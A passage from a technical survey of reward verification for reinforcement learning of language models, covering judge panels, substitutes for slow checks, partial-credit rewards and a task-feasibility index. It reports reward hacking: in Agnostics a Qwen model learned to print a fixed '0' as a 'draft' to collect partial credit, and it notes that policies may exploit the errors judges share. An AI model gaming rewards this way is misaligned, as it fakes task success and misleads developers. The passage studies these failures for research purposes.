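Tripling the grading cost therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. A developer could spend the money on more rollouts instead. An imperfect judge's signal is only $J$ times as strong as a perfect judge's, so matching the perfect judge takes $1/J$ times as many updates with $1/J$ times as many rollouts in each, or $1/J^2$ times as many rollouts in total. This holds when half the attempts are right and both kinds of error are equally common, so that noise leaves the spread of rewards unchanged. One judge with 10% errors has a $J$ of 0.8 and needs 1.56 times as many rollouts as a perfect judge. The panel has a $J$ of 0.944 and needs only 1.12 times as many, but it checks each one three times. The panel is therefore cheaper only if a check costs less than about a quarter as much as generating a rollout.

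Real judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whichever label most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

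$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine panel members agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the pairs are ambiguous, and annotators often disagreed about them, but even on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

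*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, found similar redundancy. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single judge, so correlated votes can be useful. The two studies differ on whether mixing model families helps. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, which favours mixing. In Kohli's panel, mixing made little difference, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies.

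For training, the errors that remain after voting matter more than the number of effective votes. Suppose each judge errs on 10% of attempts, and half of those errors are on attempts that every judge gets wrong. Three judges voting together then err on 5.8% of attempts, and nine err on 5.0%. Adding more judges won't lower the rate further, because voting removes only the random errors. The shared errors remain, and a policy may learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested combined judges as a source of reward.

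### Faster substitutes for a slow check

A simulator or a learned predictor can replace a check that takes too long. Rozanov and colleagues see two limits: the predictor needs training data, which slow checks produce slowly, and its predictions can differ from reality. In terms of the six properties, the developer trades coverage for speed, because the policy now learns to satisfy the predictor's approximation of the task.

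Researchers have tried this for bug repair, where running tests requires a working copy of each project's software environment. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) introduced R4P, a 32-billion-parameter model that judges patches by reading them. It judged 72.2% of patches correctly, which means a $J$ of about 0.44 if its two error rates are equal. Training a coding agent on its verdicts still raised the reward and the score on real tests, with no collapse. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes another model that scores attempts without running anything. Versions trained on different data scored a successful attempt above a failed one 73% to 81% of the time.

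A substitute is safer when it only decides which attempts get the real check, because no attempt can then earn a reward just by passing the substitute. Suppose 1% of a model's proposed syntheses would work, and a simulator accepts 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Of the proposals it accepts, 7.5% would work. A laboratory that can run 5,200 syntheses a year would then get about 389 successes instead of 52, and each result would carry 0.38 bits of information on average instead of 0.08. However, a fifth of the workable proposals would never reach the laboratory, and these may well be the unusual ones that the simulator handles badly.

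Some slow checks contain a fast one. Rozanov and colleagues break a task into stages that get stricter, so that every attempt that passes a later stage also passes the earlier ones. A GPU kernel must first compile, then run, then give correct results, and finally be fast. If an attempt does not compile, it fails early and nobody has to time it.

### Partial credit and new ways to score

Giving credit for each stage makes the reward denser, but it also rewards programs that reach a stage without attempting to solve the problem. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. A program that ignores the problem and prints "0" therefore gets 0.6.

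*Agnostics* (2025) describes a policy that exploited a much smaller reward. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Lua programs, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that finished without an error but gave wrong output. The model learned to call its answer a "draft" and print a fixed string such as "0", and it scored well below the comparison model on complete solutions.

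A reward of 0.2 for wrong output can be too high. Suppose 5% of honest attempts pass, 55% give wrong output and 40% crash. Their average reward is 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.16, while printing "0" always earns 0.2. Honest attempts earn more on average only if their pass rate is more than a quarter of their crash rate.

Developers can limit the damage. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives a reward of 0.1 for each progress message a program prints, such as one saying it has loaded the data. A separate copy of the language model inserts these messages, because the model being trained could otherwise learn to print them without doing the work.

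In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the policy compare pairs of its own bug-fixing attempts that had the same test result. Attempts with better debugging get a small bonus, which can't lift a failed attempt above a successful one. This improved Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on two sets of bugs. However, keeping the bonus small limits its influence only in groups that contain both successful and failed attempts. When every attempt fails, ordinary GRPO scales even a tiny bonus up to full size, so the policy's judgments of its own work determine the whole update.

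### Averages and weakest links

In their RL Feasibility Index, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink assume that strength in one property can mostly make up for weakness in another. The index estimates how feasible it would be to train a model by reinforcement learning on each of 17,951 tasks in O*NET, a database of American occupations.

A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first decides whether the task requires a physical body. If so, the task gets zero. Otherwise the model scores it from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

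- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
- how little the task varies from one instance to the next
- how few decisions have to follow one another
- how frequent and specific the feedback is
- how easily a program can operate the necessary tools
- whether the task leaves a concrete product to grade

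If $\bar S$ is the average of the eight scores, the index is

$$\text{RL} = \frac{\bar S - 1}{9} \times 100$$

About 44% of the tasks fail the physical test, and the rest average 52.0. Data entry keyers score highest of the 894 occupations, at 76.1, while 47 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero. Two other language models produced nearly the same ranking of occupations (correlations of about 0.97). The index also correlates at 0.91 with an earlier measure of which tasks language models can speed up, but the correlation falls to 0.38 when both measures leave out physical tasks. For example, power plant operators score high on the new index and low on the old one, while musicians do the reverse. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink leave the comparison of the index with actual automation to later work.

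A forecast of a country's electricity demand in 30 years might score 9 on seven dimensions and 1 on feedback, because the result takes so long to arrive. Its average would be 8 and its index 77.8, higher than that of any occupation. A task that scores 8 on every dimension gets the same index, but a developer could start training on that task today. (Training on forecasts of past years would avoid the wait, but the model's training data may already include the outcomes.) If the index rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them, the forecast would get zero.

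Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink weight the dimensions equally because, they argue, a task that is perfectly verifiable but impossible to simulate is no more trainable than the reverse. That is a good reason for equal weights, but it also suggests that a task needs both properties, whereas an average lets a high score on one offset a low score on the other. The physical test already works as a weakest-link rule, since no other strength can make up for failing it.

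In practice, the choice of formula may change few rankings. The eight scores tend to rise and fall together, and a single factor accounts for 69% of their variation, so tasks like the forecast are probably rare. But one model gave all eight scores in a single response, which may have made them more alike than they should be.

The economic model of Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, multiplies instead. Machines' productivity at task $i$ is

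$$\psi_i = f_i A_i^{\eta}$$

where $A_i$ is the amount of useful data and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the returns to data diminish. The coefficient $f_i$ reflects how well the task turns experience into productivity. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that it is higher for tasks that are easy to verify and lower for long tasks with sparse rewards. A task with half the $f$ needs $2^{1/\eta}$ times as much data to reach the same productivity, which is four times as much if $\eta$ is 0.5.

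Doing a task also produces data about it, so machines improve at the tasks they already do. If tasks are not too easy to substitute for one another, machines eventually do almost all of them, whatever the values of $f$. Verifiability then affects the order and timing of automation but not the end point. This result assumes that $f$ never comes close to zero for any task, which rules out a disabling weakness from the start. The model also leaves out exploitable checkers, with which further training can make a machine worse.

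For RLVR, a multiplicative model describes cost, delay, random noise and reward density fairly well. Each affects how much the policy learns in a given time, so a check's lower cost can make up for its noise, at the $1/J^2$ rate given above. But if $J$ is zero or no attempt ever succeeds, more checks don't help. Coverage and resistance to exploitation limit what the policy can learn, so if a checker rewards the wrong behavior, making it faster and cheaper only teaches the policy that behavior sooner.

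### Six tasks compared

The binding property is the one whose improvement would help training most. The ratings below are rough judgements and assume a policy that already succeeds at some of the tasks.

| Task | Cost | Delay | Noise | Reward density | Coverage | Resistance to exploitation | Binding property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-key mathematics | Very low | Under a second | Rejects 7–14% of right answers | Pass/fail | Final answer only | High | Noise |
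| Formal proof | Low | About a second | Almost none | Pass/fail, or step by step | Formal statement only | Very high | Reward density |
| Bug fixing with tests | Low per run, high to build | Minutes | Low | Pass/fail after a long attempt | Frequent gaps | Medium | Coverage |
| GPU kernels | High | 2–30 minutes | Timings vary | Pass/fail, then speed | Good on the inputs tested | Medium | Cost |
| Rubric-graded medical answers | Low | Under a second | Accepts 5–10% of unmet criteria | High | Weak | Low to medium | Coverage |
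| Chemical synthesis | High | An hour to several weeks | Experiments vary | Medium to high | High | High | Delay |

On math tasks graded against an answer key, models have improved when training gave credit for correct answers that had been wrongly rejected. Huang and colleagues found that answer-matching programs reject a larger share of correct answers as models get stronger, so the problem is likely to grow.

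Formal proof has an excellent checker, but the policy learns nothing from a theorem it never proves. If the goal is to solve particular problems rather than get better at proving theorems in general, the limit is coverage instead, because the formal statement may not match the original problem.

For bug fixing, a developer can rent more machines to run the tests, but no number of runs will reveal a fault that the tests don't check for.

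For GPU kernels, paying for the hardware is a harder problem than delay. If all the checks in a round ran at once, 650 rounds of half-hour checks would take about two weeks. But if each check occupies one GPU from start to finish, five million checks take between 167,000 and 2.5 million GPU-hours.

A more accurate judge can't make up for criteria missing from a medical rubric, but better criteria help. Gupta and Joshi report that policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them.

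In chemical synthesis, the outcome of a real reaction determines whether an attempt succeeded, so the check is hard to game. But when each synthesis takes a week, only 52 rounds of real results are possible in a year. A simulator can improve the choice of experiments in each round, but it doesn't increase the number of rounds.
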